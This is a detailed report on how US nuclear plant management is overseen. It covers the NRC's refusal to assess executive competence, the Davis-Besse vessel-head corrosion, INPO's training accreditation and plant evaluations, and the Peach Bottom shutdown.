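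The agency then redesigned its whole system for overseeing reactors. A notice in the Federal Register (1999) listed seven "cornerstones" of safety, and management was not one of them. The cornerstones covered the events that start accidents, the systems that limit them, the barriers that contain radiation, emergency preparedness, public exposure to radiation, worker exposure to radiation, and security. Inspectors would combine their findings with 20 numerical indicators to place each plant in one of four performance bands.

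### Whether the NRC was right

The NRC objects in principle that judging management comes too close to doing it. William Travers, Callan's successor, argued for the NRC in a May 2004 letter to GAO that direct involvement in safety culture and organisational structure "crosses over to a management function". But the NRC examines reactor operators without operating reactors, so assessing someone's competence does not require doing that person's job. The objection is stronger against licensing executives. A company could defend itself after an accident by pointing out that the NRC had approved its chief nuclear officer, and the NRC might hesitate to criticise someone it had approved. Neither problem arises in the same way with option 3, under which inspectors would only have looked for signs of poor management.

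The same letter called evaluations of safety culture subjective. This is a fair concern, especially when findings can lead to penalties. If an inspector reports a leaking valve, the company can measure the leak, but it has no comparable way to check a finding that its site vice-president has poor judgement. Ordinary inspections can also be subjective, though. Several current and former inspectors had told GAO that they could not easily distinguish a safe plant from an unsafe one.

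GAO had the stronger argument on timing. Millstone's managers made their damaging decisions years before the plant closed, and an inspector who waited for equipment to fail would have learned of those decisions late. But GAO chose its three plants because they had problems, and it did not show how many well-run plants had managers who made similar decisions. It therefore could not say how often an assessment would have raised a false alarm. Experts at an NRC workshop in August 1997 agreed that management affects how people and equipment perform, but this does not mean anyone could measure management well enough to predict which plant would have problems next.

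The three plants also provide some evidence against relying on the competence of individuals. Salem changed its senior managers several times without solving its problems. Cooper hired a new management team before its restart in 1995, and within months the NRC again reported serious weaknesses. At Millstone, senior NRC officials took their concerns to the company's board of trustees in 1995, and the company replaced many senior managers, but the improvements the NRC wanted did not follow. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that reorganisations and new programmes at Millstone had lulled the agency's staff into waiting too long. An impressive new executive could have had the same effect under option 5, especially one officially found competent.

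### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The policy's most serious test came at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had bulged. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the vessel head gave way.

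According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), had seen signs of a leak for years. Staff cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. Managers treated the cleaning as routine maintenance and did not find the source of the acid. Photographs taken during a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head. The company recorded that workers had then cleaned the head, but they had not finished the job.

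In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked FENOC to inspect its own tubes by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. FENOC wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on a mid-February shutdown. An NRC task force later found that FENOC's statements to the agency that autumn were inconsistent with other information about the plant.

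FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) named management oversight as one of four causes, along with the corrective action programme, technical rigour and compliance with the company's own programmes. The NRC's task force also found that the plant had put production ahead of safety and that senior managers had not asked enough questions. The company kept to its explanation even after consultants working on its insurance claim argued that most of the damage had happened quickly. In its *Response to Demand for Information* (2007), FENOC told the NRC that it had not meant to dispute that it could have found the leak earlier by cleaning the vessel head.

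What the directors knew is less clear. GAO did not examine the company's role, because the NRC and the Department of Justice were still investigating it, and the published findings on management mostly concern the people running the plant. The company changed its reporting lines afterwards. In its slides, FENOC (2003) acknowledged that the old organisation had "allowed oversight to become part of the problem". The new organisation chart includes quality assurance oversight and a nuclear committee of the board of directors. Such a committee gives directors a regular occasion to ask about the plant, but they still depend on someone telling them about problems such as the repeated build-up of acid in the air coolers.

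NRC inspectors had many of the same warnings as the managers. They knew that unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but did not pursue it because the limit was one gallon. Neither of the two inspectors based at the plant recalled seeing the photographs, and one said they would not have seemed significant at the time. The regional office's position of senior engineer responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant for much of the period. From the start of the new oversight system in April 2000 until the discovery, the plant received only green ratings, the best available.

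The Commission had wanted inspectors to judge management by its results, and at Davis-Besse the results looked good. The NRC regarded the company as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely to discover its mistake.

Option 3 or 4 would have given inspectors a reason to ask why managers accepted so much cleaning, though the same inspectors might still have accepted the company's explanation. Option 5 looks less useful here, because Davis-Besse's managers were criticized for what they tolerated and prioritized, and a test of knowledge and experience might not have revealed either.

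### Safety culture after Davis-Besse

Before letting the plant restart, the NRC did examine its safety culture. A special inspection team, which included research staff and consultants, looked at how the company measured its safety culture and protected employees who raised concerns (NRC 2004). In December 2003 the agency noted significant improvement but was not sure it would last. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers thought management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. By the time the NRC approved the restart in March 2004, the shutdown had cost about $640 million.

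GAO recommended that the NRC develop a method for assessing safety culture at every plant. It noted that regulators in Canada, Finland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere already assessed safety culture or reviewed companies' own assessments. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had given similar advice. The NRC refused in its May 2004 letter. It added that it did not assess "licensee management competence, capability, or optimal organizational structure" as part of safety culture and had no plans to do so.

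In 2006, the NRC changed its position on safety culture, but not on competence. Since July of that year, according to GAO's follow-up to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), inspectors have used broader definitions of three "cross-cutting" issues: how a plant finds and fixes problems, how people perform their work, and whether employees feel free to raise concerns. If the same substantial issue appeared in three consecutive assessments, the NRC could ask the company for a formal evaluation of its safety culture, and in some cases for an independent one. GAO's 2006 review, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called this the agency's first major step to address a significant weakness in its oversight.

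The change added much of option 4's subject matter, such as culture and learning, but kept option 2's method, in which inspectors start from a finding about the plant and then ask what weakness in the organisation contributed to it. Inspectors had found little wrong at Davis-Besse before 2002, so this method would have given them little to start from. In 2011 the Commission also issued a policy statement on safety culture, which sets out what it expects of licensees but is not an enforceable regulation.

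### The powers that remain

The NRC still has some control over who runs a nuclear company, mostly at initial licensing and after serious wrongdoing. Before it grants an operating licence, it must find that the applicant is "technically and financially qualified". The technical finding covers the company as a whole, and the NRC bases it largely on the organisation and staffing described in the application. The company can later replace every executive without a new finding. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC ask about an applicant's character, which allowed honesty to become an issue in the Unit 1 case.

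The NRC conducts another review when the plant or its owner is sold, because nobody may transfer a licence without the agency's consent. If a new company will operate the reactor, the NRC considers whether that company is technically qualified. But when the NRC simplified its procedures for transfers, it explained that a typical review largely concerns whether the new licensee can pay for operation and eventual decommissioning.

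The NRC can also act against individuals for deliberate misconduct. Since 1991 its regulations have prohibited licensees' employees and contractors from knowingly causing a violation or knowingly giving the agency materially false or incomplete information. The NRC can ban offenders from licensed work even if they hold no operator's licence, so the rule applies to executives, but it does not cover managers who are merely incompetent.

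Even deliberate misconduct can be hard to prove. In January 2006 the NRC banned David Geisen, Davis-Besse's former manager of design engineering, for five years over statements the company had made about its inspections of the vessel head. A federal jury convicted him the following year. But the jury could convict if it thought Geisen had deliberately avoided learning the truth, whereas the NRC's order alleged that he actually knew the statements were false. In 2009 an NRC hearing board decided that the staff had not proved this and lifted the ban. The Commission upheld the decision in 2010. By then Geisen had been out of the industry for most of the five years.

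Penalties against the company were easier to impose. The NRC fined it more than $5 million (NRC, *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*), and it paid another $28 million under an agreement with the Department of Justice to avoid prosecution.

### The policy in 2026

The 1998 decision still appears to be NRC policy in December 2026, as the Commission is not known to have withdrawn it. The 2004 letter remains the agency's clearest later statement on management competence. The spending ban covered only the years up to 2000, but no programme for assessing managers followed. Neither Part 53 nor the main provisions of the July proposal set qualifications for executives. INPO, the companies' own institute, evaluates plant managers and executives, and some foreign regulators approve them by name.

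## How the US industry accredits training programmes

INPO's closest connection to federal law is accreditation, the industry's formal approval of a plant's training programmes. The NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a plant complies with the training rule, 10 CFR 50.120. INPO accredits programmes rather than people, so a chief nuclear officer cannot hold an accreditation. But a plant's managers have to criticise its training programmes in writing and then defend them before a board, most of whose members come from outside the nuclear companies.

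### The twelve programmes

Each plant needs accreditation for twelve training programmes, six in operations and six in maintenance and technical work, according to *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs' Accreditation*, an account by Entergy, which runs several American plants. Nine of the twelve match the job categories in 10 CFR 50.120. The other three are for reactor operators, senior reactor operators, and the continuing training of licensed staff. Plants present the operations programmes and the maintenance and technical programmes at separate hearings. Arkansas Nuclear One, for example, renewed accreditation for its operations programmes in 2019 and was due to present the others in 2020.

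### Self-evaluation and the visiting team

The plant first evaluates its own training. According to the National Academy for Nuclear Training's *The Process for Accreditation of Training in the Nuclear Power Industry* (1993), senior managers oversee this self-evaluation, and line managers take part alongside the training staff. They compare each programme with INPO's written objectives and report its weaknesses, their causes and what the plant is doing about them. For instance, if technicians kept reassembling a type of valve wrongly, the evaluators should explain whether the course taught the task badly or left it out.

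A team of INPO staff and nuclear company employees then visits the plant. Its members watch training sessions, interview managers and instructors, check the instructors' qualifications and study the plant's operating record. In 1993, a renewal followed roughly this schedule:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Five months before the hearing | The plant submits its self-evaluation report |
| Four months before | The team's manager visits to collect material and discuss the report |
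| Three months before | The full team visits |
| Hearing | Board members question the plant's managers and vote |
| Shortly afterwards | The company's chief executive receives the final report |
| Six months afterwards | The plant may have to report its progress, if it had significant weaknesses |

INPO has lengthened the time between accreditation renewals from about four years in 1993 to six years now, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Miller (2023), in *Coordination Meeting on Training–Related Issues*, reported after the annual meeting between the NRC and INPO that, from July 2023, INPO also planned to replace the single team visit with continuous monitoring, several site visits and a readiness review before the hearing. Several visits should make it harder for a plant to win renewal by looking its best for one week. But with six years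 between hearings, a plant could change its senior managers more than once before it next appears before the board.

### The National Nuclear Accrediting Board

INPO sets the standards and prepares the report, but the National Nuclear Accrediting Board makes every accreditation decision. Under the 1993 procedure, five members sit at each hearing. One comes from a training organisation in another industry, one comes from higher education, and the NRC nominates one. The other two normally come from nuclear companies. According to a National Academies biography, an engineering professor served on the board from 2004 to 2008, and the nuclear company Holtec describes a retired chief nuclear officer as a current member. The board gets its authority from INPO's member companies, so it is independent of the plant under review but less clearly independent of the industry.

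The board can accredit a new programme or defer the decision until the plant has corrected specified problems. For an existing programme, it can renew accreditation, impose probation for a set period or withdraw accreditation.

The hearings seem to be more than a formality. NRC staff watched 21 sessions in 2003. The NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004) praised the members' preparation and their scepticism towards very favourable reports from the visiting teams. Members also pressed managers on whether their corrections would last.

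### From a policy statement to a binding rule

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 became law in January 1983, before INPO had accredited any programmes. Section 306 gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission guidance" on training plant staff. The accrediting board held its first formal meeting that August and approved five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant in South Carolina.

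NRC staff proposed a regulation in February 1984, and the companies objected. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned the Commission that a rule would "end the march to excellence", according to the NRC's history *Training and Qualification*. The argument was that companies would settle for the legal minimum once there was one. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky was unconvinced. The companies had also been lobbying for weak requirements on shift experience, and he took this as a sign that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

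The Commission largely sided with the companies. In March 1985 it issued a policy statement that endorsed accreditation and promised no new training rules for two years if the industry kept its commitments. INPO set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training that September to run the process, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Its new president, Zack Pate, said INPO would publicly name companies that missed their deadlines and that they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment". NRC staff applied their own criteria to accredited programmes at eight utilities and found that training was improving. The Commission renewed its endorsement in 1988.

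Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that Congress had asked for requirements but the NRC had given only advice. A federal appeals court dismissed the group's first lawsuit because it came too late to challenge the 1985 statement and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal to write a rule. The 1988 statement gave Public Citizen another chance to sue, and in April 1990 the same court ruled in the group's favour, holding that the NRC "must establish instructional requirements, and nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". The court based its ruling on the lack of a binding requirement, not on any failure of accreditation. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision that November.

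The Commission then kept changes to a minimum. In 1991 it unanimously rejected its staff's first draft rule as "highly prescriptive" and told the staff to write one covering the same jobs as the industry's programme. The final rule of April 1993 leaves out plant managers and executives partly because the NRC copied the scope of that voluntary programme, in which the companies had not included them.

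### Why plants still use accreditation

The 1993 rule requires a systems approach to training but does not require accreditation. The current agreement between the NRC and INPO, signed in 2022, describes accreditation as "a means but not a requirement" for complying with the rule, according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026). A company could ask the NRC to judge its training directly, and the agency has published criteria for that review.

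The NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023) confirmed that every operating plant had accredited programmes by May 2023. INPO expects its members to have them, and every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. Accreditation also saves work when someone applies for an operator's licence, because the company can certify that the candidate completed an accredited programme instead of sending the NRC details of their training and experience. It also means the NRC needs fewer inspectors.

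### Probation and withdrawal

A programme on probation is still accredited, and the plant can keep running. The NRC does not assume the plant has broken the rule, because INPO accredits programmes to a "standard of excellence" above the legal minimum. NRC staff read INPO's report, discuss it with the licensee and decide whether the problems affect safety. If not, the NRC takes no further action.

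When a training programme is on probation, INPO's chief executive can raise the problem with the company's chief executive and, if necessary, its board of directors. If the company still does not respond, INPO can suspend its membership.

Withdrawal would be more serious, because the NRC could no longer assume that the plant was complying. The company would have to explain how it met the rule without accreditation. The NRC would normally inspect the programme. After the first inspection, it would reconsider at least once a year how much more inspection was needed, until the board restored accreditation. As of January 2026, the board had never withdrawn accreditation because of poor training.

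This clean record could mean that plants correct their problems while on probation, or that the board is reluctant to use its strongest penalty. An incident in 2003 gives some reason to suspect reluctance. Just before a plant's managers came in for their hearing, board members asked INPO's staff what harm probation would do. An NRC observer noticed, and the agency raised the matter with INPO so that such concerns would not influence the board's decisions. The NRC report omits the plant's name and the result of the vote.

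It is also hard to tell how often the board imposes probation. INPO keeps each plant's accreditation results private, and NRC inspectors record that they have read the accreditation report but do not give the programme's status. The NRC's reports for 2003 and 2022 give the number of hearings but not the number of probations or deferrals. Confidentiality probably makes managers more willing to admit weaknesses, but it also spares a plant on probation the public embarrassment that Pate once promised.

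### How the NRC checks the process

The NRC checks accreditation mainly by observing the process. Its staff attended 19 of 20 board hearings between May 2022 and May 2023, and accompanied one visiting team in 2022, at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. The two organisations also meet every year to discuss accreditation, and the NRC scheduled the 2026 meeting for 26 August.

These observations take the place of routine inspections of most training programmes. The NRC regularly inspects the continuing training of licensed operators, but it usually inspects other programmes only when something has gone wrong and poor training may be a cause.

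From 2018 to 2022, NRC inspectors attributed only 35 of 1,912 findings to training, all of them of very low safety significance. However, inspectors who rarely examine a training programme will mostly notice its faults after someone has made a mistake. Even then, they may blame carelessness when the person had never learned the task properly.

Inspectors found serious weaknesses in 2003. At one plant, some lesson plans for new operators were technically wrong and some instructors did not know the plant well enough, so the company suspended the course while it corrected the material. In another case, a marking error let operators who had failed a written examination return to the controls. Ten reactors, including Davis-Besse, had more than twice the national average of training problems, although Davis-Besse's total was probably raised by the NRC's unusually close inspection before its restart.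 None of the ten lost accreditation, and the NRC still concluded that accreditation was a reliable sign of a working systems approach. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but accreditation does not guarantee that every course is sound.

### What accreditation shows about managers

Accreditation provides some evidence of management performance but little of management competence, in the terms the NRC's staff used in 1998. The self-evaluation shows whether managers can find faults in their own organisation. The hearing tests whether they understand those faults. It also makes line managers answer for training, so they cannot leave it entirely to the training department.

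If a plant manager keeps taking technicians out of class to finish overdue repairs, the visiting team could notice the missed classes, and the board could ask the manager to explain them. But an accreditation review would probably miss it if the same manager put off work on a backup generator to save money. Accreditation also applies to the programme rather than the manager, so a plant keeps it even if a poor manager replaces a good one soon after the hearing.

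It will be harder to hold line managers responsible for training if reactor suppliers provide more of it. In 2021 NuScale, which designs small reactors, told the NRC that it planned a central, INPO-accredited facility where its customers could meet the operator training requirements (NRC's *Public Involvement in Operator Licensing*). One expert facility might well teach better than several small companies could, but a company that buys training still needs managers who can judge its quality. Metropolitan Edison also relied on its reactor's manufacturer for part of its operators' training before the Three Mile Island accident.

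### INPO's courses for managers and directors

INPO teaches senior managers separately. In 2022 it ran about 100 leadership seminars and courses for about 1,800 people, from first-level supervisors to members of boards of directors, according to Miller. They included a course in senior nuclear plant management and two courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one on reactor technology and one on nuclear operational risk. NRC staff give presentations and answer questions during the risk course. INPO slides from about 2007 also list a directors' institute and a seminar for new chief executives.

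A director with a finance background could learn from such a course why a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and therefore why the backup generators matter. But federal rules do not require these courses, and the 2022 total of 1,800 does not show how many participants were directors or whether anyone tested what the participants had learned.

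## How the US industry judges its own executives

INPO also judges how well its members run their plants. Its teams evaluate every American nuclear plant about once every two years, give it a rating and report to the company's chief executive in person. Much of this work is assessing management performance. The NRC decided in 1998 not to develop such an assessment itself.

### The founding of INPO

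The Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The companies had a strong reason to agree, because another accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant, including the well-run ones. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee". In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main history of what followed, Joseph Rees considered it a surprising success for self-regulation.

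INPO's founders first wanted directors from outside the nuclear industry. Others argued that the companies would not accept such a board's authority, and the seats went to the companies' own executives. In 2007 the board had twelve chief executives and two company presidents, and members' dues provided most of the $81.6 million budget. An advisory council, drawn mainly from outside the industry, can make suggestions but does not run INPO.

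### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a visiting team of 15 to 20 people, including INPO staff, senior operators and other specialists on loan from different companies, and an executive from elsewhere in the industry as an adviser. The team looks at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiological protection, chemistry and training. It watches crews on the simulator and, where possible, during a real shutdown or start-up. It also studies matters that no single department controls, such as safety culture and the plant's ability to learn from mistakes. The team manager concentrates on leadership.

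A visit like this could catch a plant manager who passes an accreditation hearing but puts off work on a backup generator. The maintenance specialist would see the overdue job, and the team manager could ask who had agreed to the delay and why.

At an exit meeting, the team tells the chief executive what the plant does well and where it must improve. It often adds impressions it considers too subjective for the written report. The company has to commit to specific corrections, and the next team checks them.

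The chief executive also receives a rating of the plant. INPO introduced the practice after a meeting of chief executives in 1983, and later settled on a scale from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin is substantially reduced. More recently the scale has had four grades. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative at Nine Mile Point in New York State, told members that 20 evaluators had spent two weeks there and found five strengths and two areas for improvement. The plant had a rating of 2, and people there hoped to raise it to 1.

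INPO evaluates head offices less often than plants. As of 2007, companies with several plants had a corporate evaluation every four to six years. INPO carried out three of these in 2006, compared with 33 evaluations and international peer reviews of plants. The corporate teams look at how head office sets standards and how it oversees and supports its plants. They do not certify that a particular executive or director is fit for the post.

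Between visits, INPO now monitors data that every plant reports in the same form, and it pays most attention to the plants that seem to need it. In January 2026, just under 70% of plants were in the category that gets the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

### The chief executives' meeting

A chief executive told Rees how INPO disclosed the ratings, and Taylor and Wolak reproduce the account. Once a year Zack Pate, then INPO's president, gathered the chief executives in a room and showed them every company's ratings by name. Those rated 1 received praise and a plaque, while those rated 4 or 5 came last and had to listen to a frank discussion of their problems. The executive called this "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because nobody wanted to look like a poor performer.

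Claims Journal reported in 2010 that executives had to attend the meeting on evaluations, and that those with poorly performing plants had to explain to the others what they were doing about them. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, admitted that he knew much more about what was happening at the company's two reactors than at some of its coal-fired units.

INPO at first sent its written report on each plant to the whole industry, but Rees found that staff had written the reports very cautiously because chief executives worried about where criticism might lead. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, credited the change with making discussions more candid.

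### Insurance, shared liability and escalation

The companies also have a financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each licensee must buy as much private liability insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than that, all the licensees pay an additional premium afterwards, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI. A company in Arizona could therefore have to help pay for an accident in Ohio, however well it runs its own plant. This gives it a reason to care how the Ohio plant is run.

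A plant's INPO rating is one factor in what it pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which may read the evaluation reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. NEIL is a mutual insurer that the companies set up, and it covers damage to a plant and the cost of buying replacement electricity. It is unclear how much a bad rating adds to the premium. GAO found in 1991 that the companies' liability insurers did not receive the reports.

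If a member ignores a serious safety problem, INPO can take the same steps it can take when a training programme is on probation, up to suspending the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. It can't order a plant to close, but in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them.

INPO must make sure the NRC hears about any defect that the law requires the company to report. Since August 1990 the NRC has also told its resident inspectors to read every INPO evaluation report and compare it with their own findings. The inspectors may not keep a copy of the report or base enforcement on it, so the NRC has to establish any violation itself.

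### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, showed how these pressures work on executives who resist them. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant and owned it with three other companies. In January 1988 Pate sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a twelve-page letter that listed INPO's dealings with the company since 1984. The company's president, John Austin, passed the letter to the NRC, and Austin (1988) includes the full text.

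INPO's evaluators had found declining performance as early as December 1984. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers at the plant were reluctant to enforce high standards because they thought head office might overrule them. A year later INPO gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate found the company defensive at the exit meeting. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods, he went to Philadelphia to see Everett and Austin privately. The NRC criticised the plant's management that June, and its chairman met Everett in November.

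INPO's next evaluation, in October 1986, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. Late that year the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's management. When that brought no change, they went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The company's investigators heard allegations against almost every control room operator. Witnesses described operators sleeping, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. One witness recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

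Everett asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The panel and INPO soon concluded that the main problem was at head office. On 28 August 1987, Pate told a special committee of directors, at its request, that the company had not changed its basic approach to managing nuclear operations and that improvements at the plant were unlikely to last. Austin disputed this two weeks later, saying that a consulting firm had traced the problems to the plant alone, but the firm's president told Pate the opposite the next day.

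Philadelphia Electric nevertheless gave the NRC its own version on 14 September, and the commissioners did not accept it. INPO evaluated the plant that month and rated it 5 again. When INPO's team presented more findings in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems, since the company had just reorganised.

Pate wrote his letter on 11 January 1988, after members of the directors' committee visited INPO. He called the shift workers' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but blamed the corporate organisation for accepting low standards. The company had removed operators and managers at the plant from their jobs, but nobody at head office seemed to have faced consequences. Pate expected little from a reorganisation that moved the same managers into new posts and added one senior outsider. INPO asked Everett to share the letter with the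 plant's other owners, NEIL and the head of the NRC, and supplied copies for every director.

Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Five days later he resigned, according to a chronology by the local campaign group TMIA. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988) recorded the rest of the changes on 7 March. The directors had elected Joseph Paquette as president and Corbin McNeill as head of nuclear operations, and Everett would retire as chairman and chief executive in April. The company's press release, in the NRC's files, shows that Everett was to stay on the board as chairman of its executive committee. McNeill had commanded a Navy submarine and managed the FitzPatrick plant. Paquette had been the company's head of finance until 1986, and the directors intended to make him chief executive.

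That August the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, its largest penalty against a utility at the time, and the company decided not to contest it, according to *The Nation* in the Los Angeles Times (1988). The commissioners allowed Peach Bottom to restart in April 1989. Philadelphia Electric estimated that the shutdown had cost it about $300 million by then.

Before the NRC ordered the plant shut down, INPO had pressed Everett and Austin for more than two years without success. It had also raised the plant's rating a few months before the NRC learned that operators were sleeping. The directors acted once the plant was closed and losing money, and after the NRC had rejected the company's explanation. Taylor and Wolak, who rely on Rees for the case, leave out the shutdown order and present it as an example of INPO enforcing its recommendations against strong resistance. Pate's chronology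 shows no contact between INPO and the directors' committee until five months after the shutdown. Until then, the other directors depended on Everett, who chaired the board, to tell them what INPO thought. INPO's most useful contribution was to tell them, with years of evidence, that the trouble included the executives who reported to them.

### The evidence on safety and reliability

American plants have improved a great deal since INPO began work. The first three rows below come from INPO, and the last comes from research that Taylor and Wolak cite.

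| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum possible) | From 63% at a typical plant in the early 1980s to a median above 91% in 2007 |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns | From six a year at a typical plant in the early 1980s to none at most plants in 2007 |
| Workers' collective radiation dose and accident rate | Each seven times lower in 2007 than in the 1980s |
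| INPO's overall performance index | Almost doubled between 1995 and 2004 |

It is much harder to show how much of this INPO caused. The capacity factor had been rising since the early 1970s, when it was below 50%. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies' research institute developed standard safety guidelines. All the companies joined INPO at the start, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Major accidents are also so rare that several decades without one are weak evidence.

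The most informative study that Taylor and Wolak cite is a 1996 paper by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell. They used the time reactors ran between unplanned shutdowns to estimate the risk that a running reactor would have one at any given moment. This risk was already falling as plants gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island, and the plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Pressure from INPO on the worst performers could explain this pattern, but the NRC was pressing them too, and a plant with an unusually bad record will often improve partly by chance.

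Two rival explanations, company consolidation and competitive wholesale electricity markets, do not fit these early gains well because both developments came mostly later. The number of plant operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2011, and competitive markets spread mainly after the study. Both matter much more for the improvements of the late 1990s and 2000s. A large company could use the same procedures at all its plants. An owner who sold power at market prices lost money whenever a reactor stood idle, and researchers have linked these markets to further gains in capacity factor. Some state regulators had already created a similar incentive. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed price for its electricity, well above the running cost, so it earned more the longer the reactors ran.

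These incentives favour reliability, which usually helps safety but can conflict with it. Taylor and Wolak warned that an owner might keep a reactor running despite doubts about its safety when electricity prices were very high. Prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) briefly describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A better test would be whether plants with poor ratings later had more trouble than others, but outsiders can't easily check this while the ratings are confidential. INPO probably helped, particularly in its first fifteen years, but its share of the improvement is unknown.

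### Secrecy, self-interest and missed problems

Confidentiality also keeps safety information from the public. GAO found that about a dozen times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the companies privately. GAO recommended issuing the notices anyway. When GAO asked whether INPO's own reports should also be public, INPO officials argued that disclosure would make companies defensive, less open with evaluators, and inclined to aim for the legal minimum. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 1990, when it let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on events at plants. In the Peach Bottom case, Pennsylvania ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files in September 1988, but it gained access to confidential material only through an agreement with the company the following February.

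Another worry is that the NRC might leave too much to INPO. The agency told GAO that it worked independently, and GAO found no evidence that it was using INPO's evaluations in place of inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut its team inspections of how companies controlled their plants from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO had begun similar evaluations that NRC staff considered more thorough.

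The companies that INPO judges provide its money, its directors and many of its evaluators. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, argues that the large utilities control INPO and that it has become a bloated monopoly with no reason to consider costs. Devanney would have competing inspectors report to insurers instead, but still thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier that the chief executives on the board expect INPO to be demanding. They have good reason to be hard on a badly run plant, since an accident there could ruin their own business, but less reason to support a standard that would be expensive for all of them or to let the public see their weaknesses.

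INPO has also missed serious problems. In a 2007 report, it called the corrosion at Davis-Besse a "defining moment" for the industry, and it had managers at every plant study the case. But INPO also wrote in that report that no plant had received a 5, the lowest rating, for more than a decade, so it never gave Davis-Besse that rating while acid was eating through the reactor vessel head.

### New reactor companies in 2026

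INPO's methods work best when every company with a reactor takes part, but some of the newest reactor developers have not joined. In April 2026 Camacho reported for E&E News on nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme, which aimed to have new reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July. Only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for suppliers, which is looser than full membership. INPO wrote in 2007 that suppliers exchange experience with the members, while the members host evaluations and receive ratings.

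Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme in 2026. Three other companies said they might take part in INPO's programmes, and the remaining four did not reply or did not say. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the undecided companies, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee commercial microreactors. He also questioned how well INPO's model suited small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought newcomers had not yet seen INPO's benefits and were likely to regard it as more red tape.

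Place said INPO's supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors, seven more companies had signed confidentiality agreements, and INPO was in early contact with another five. But in January INPO had still not decided what support to offer the pilot reactors.

Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections at power plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This argument is reasonable for companies that INPO has evaluated for decades, although the public cannot check those evaluations. It does not apply to companies that INPO has never evaluated. Fewer inspections could also weaken INPO, whose influence may depend on the threat of NRC action. Philadelphia Electric's executives ignored INPO's warnings until the NRC closed their plant.

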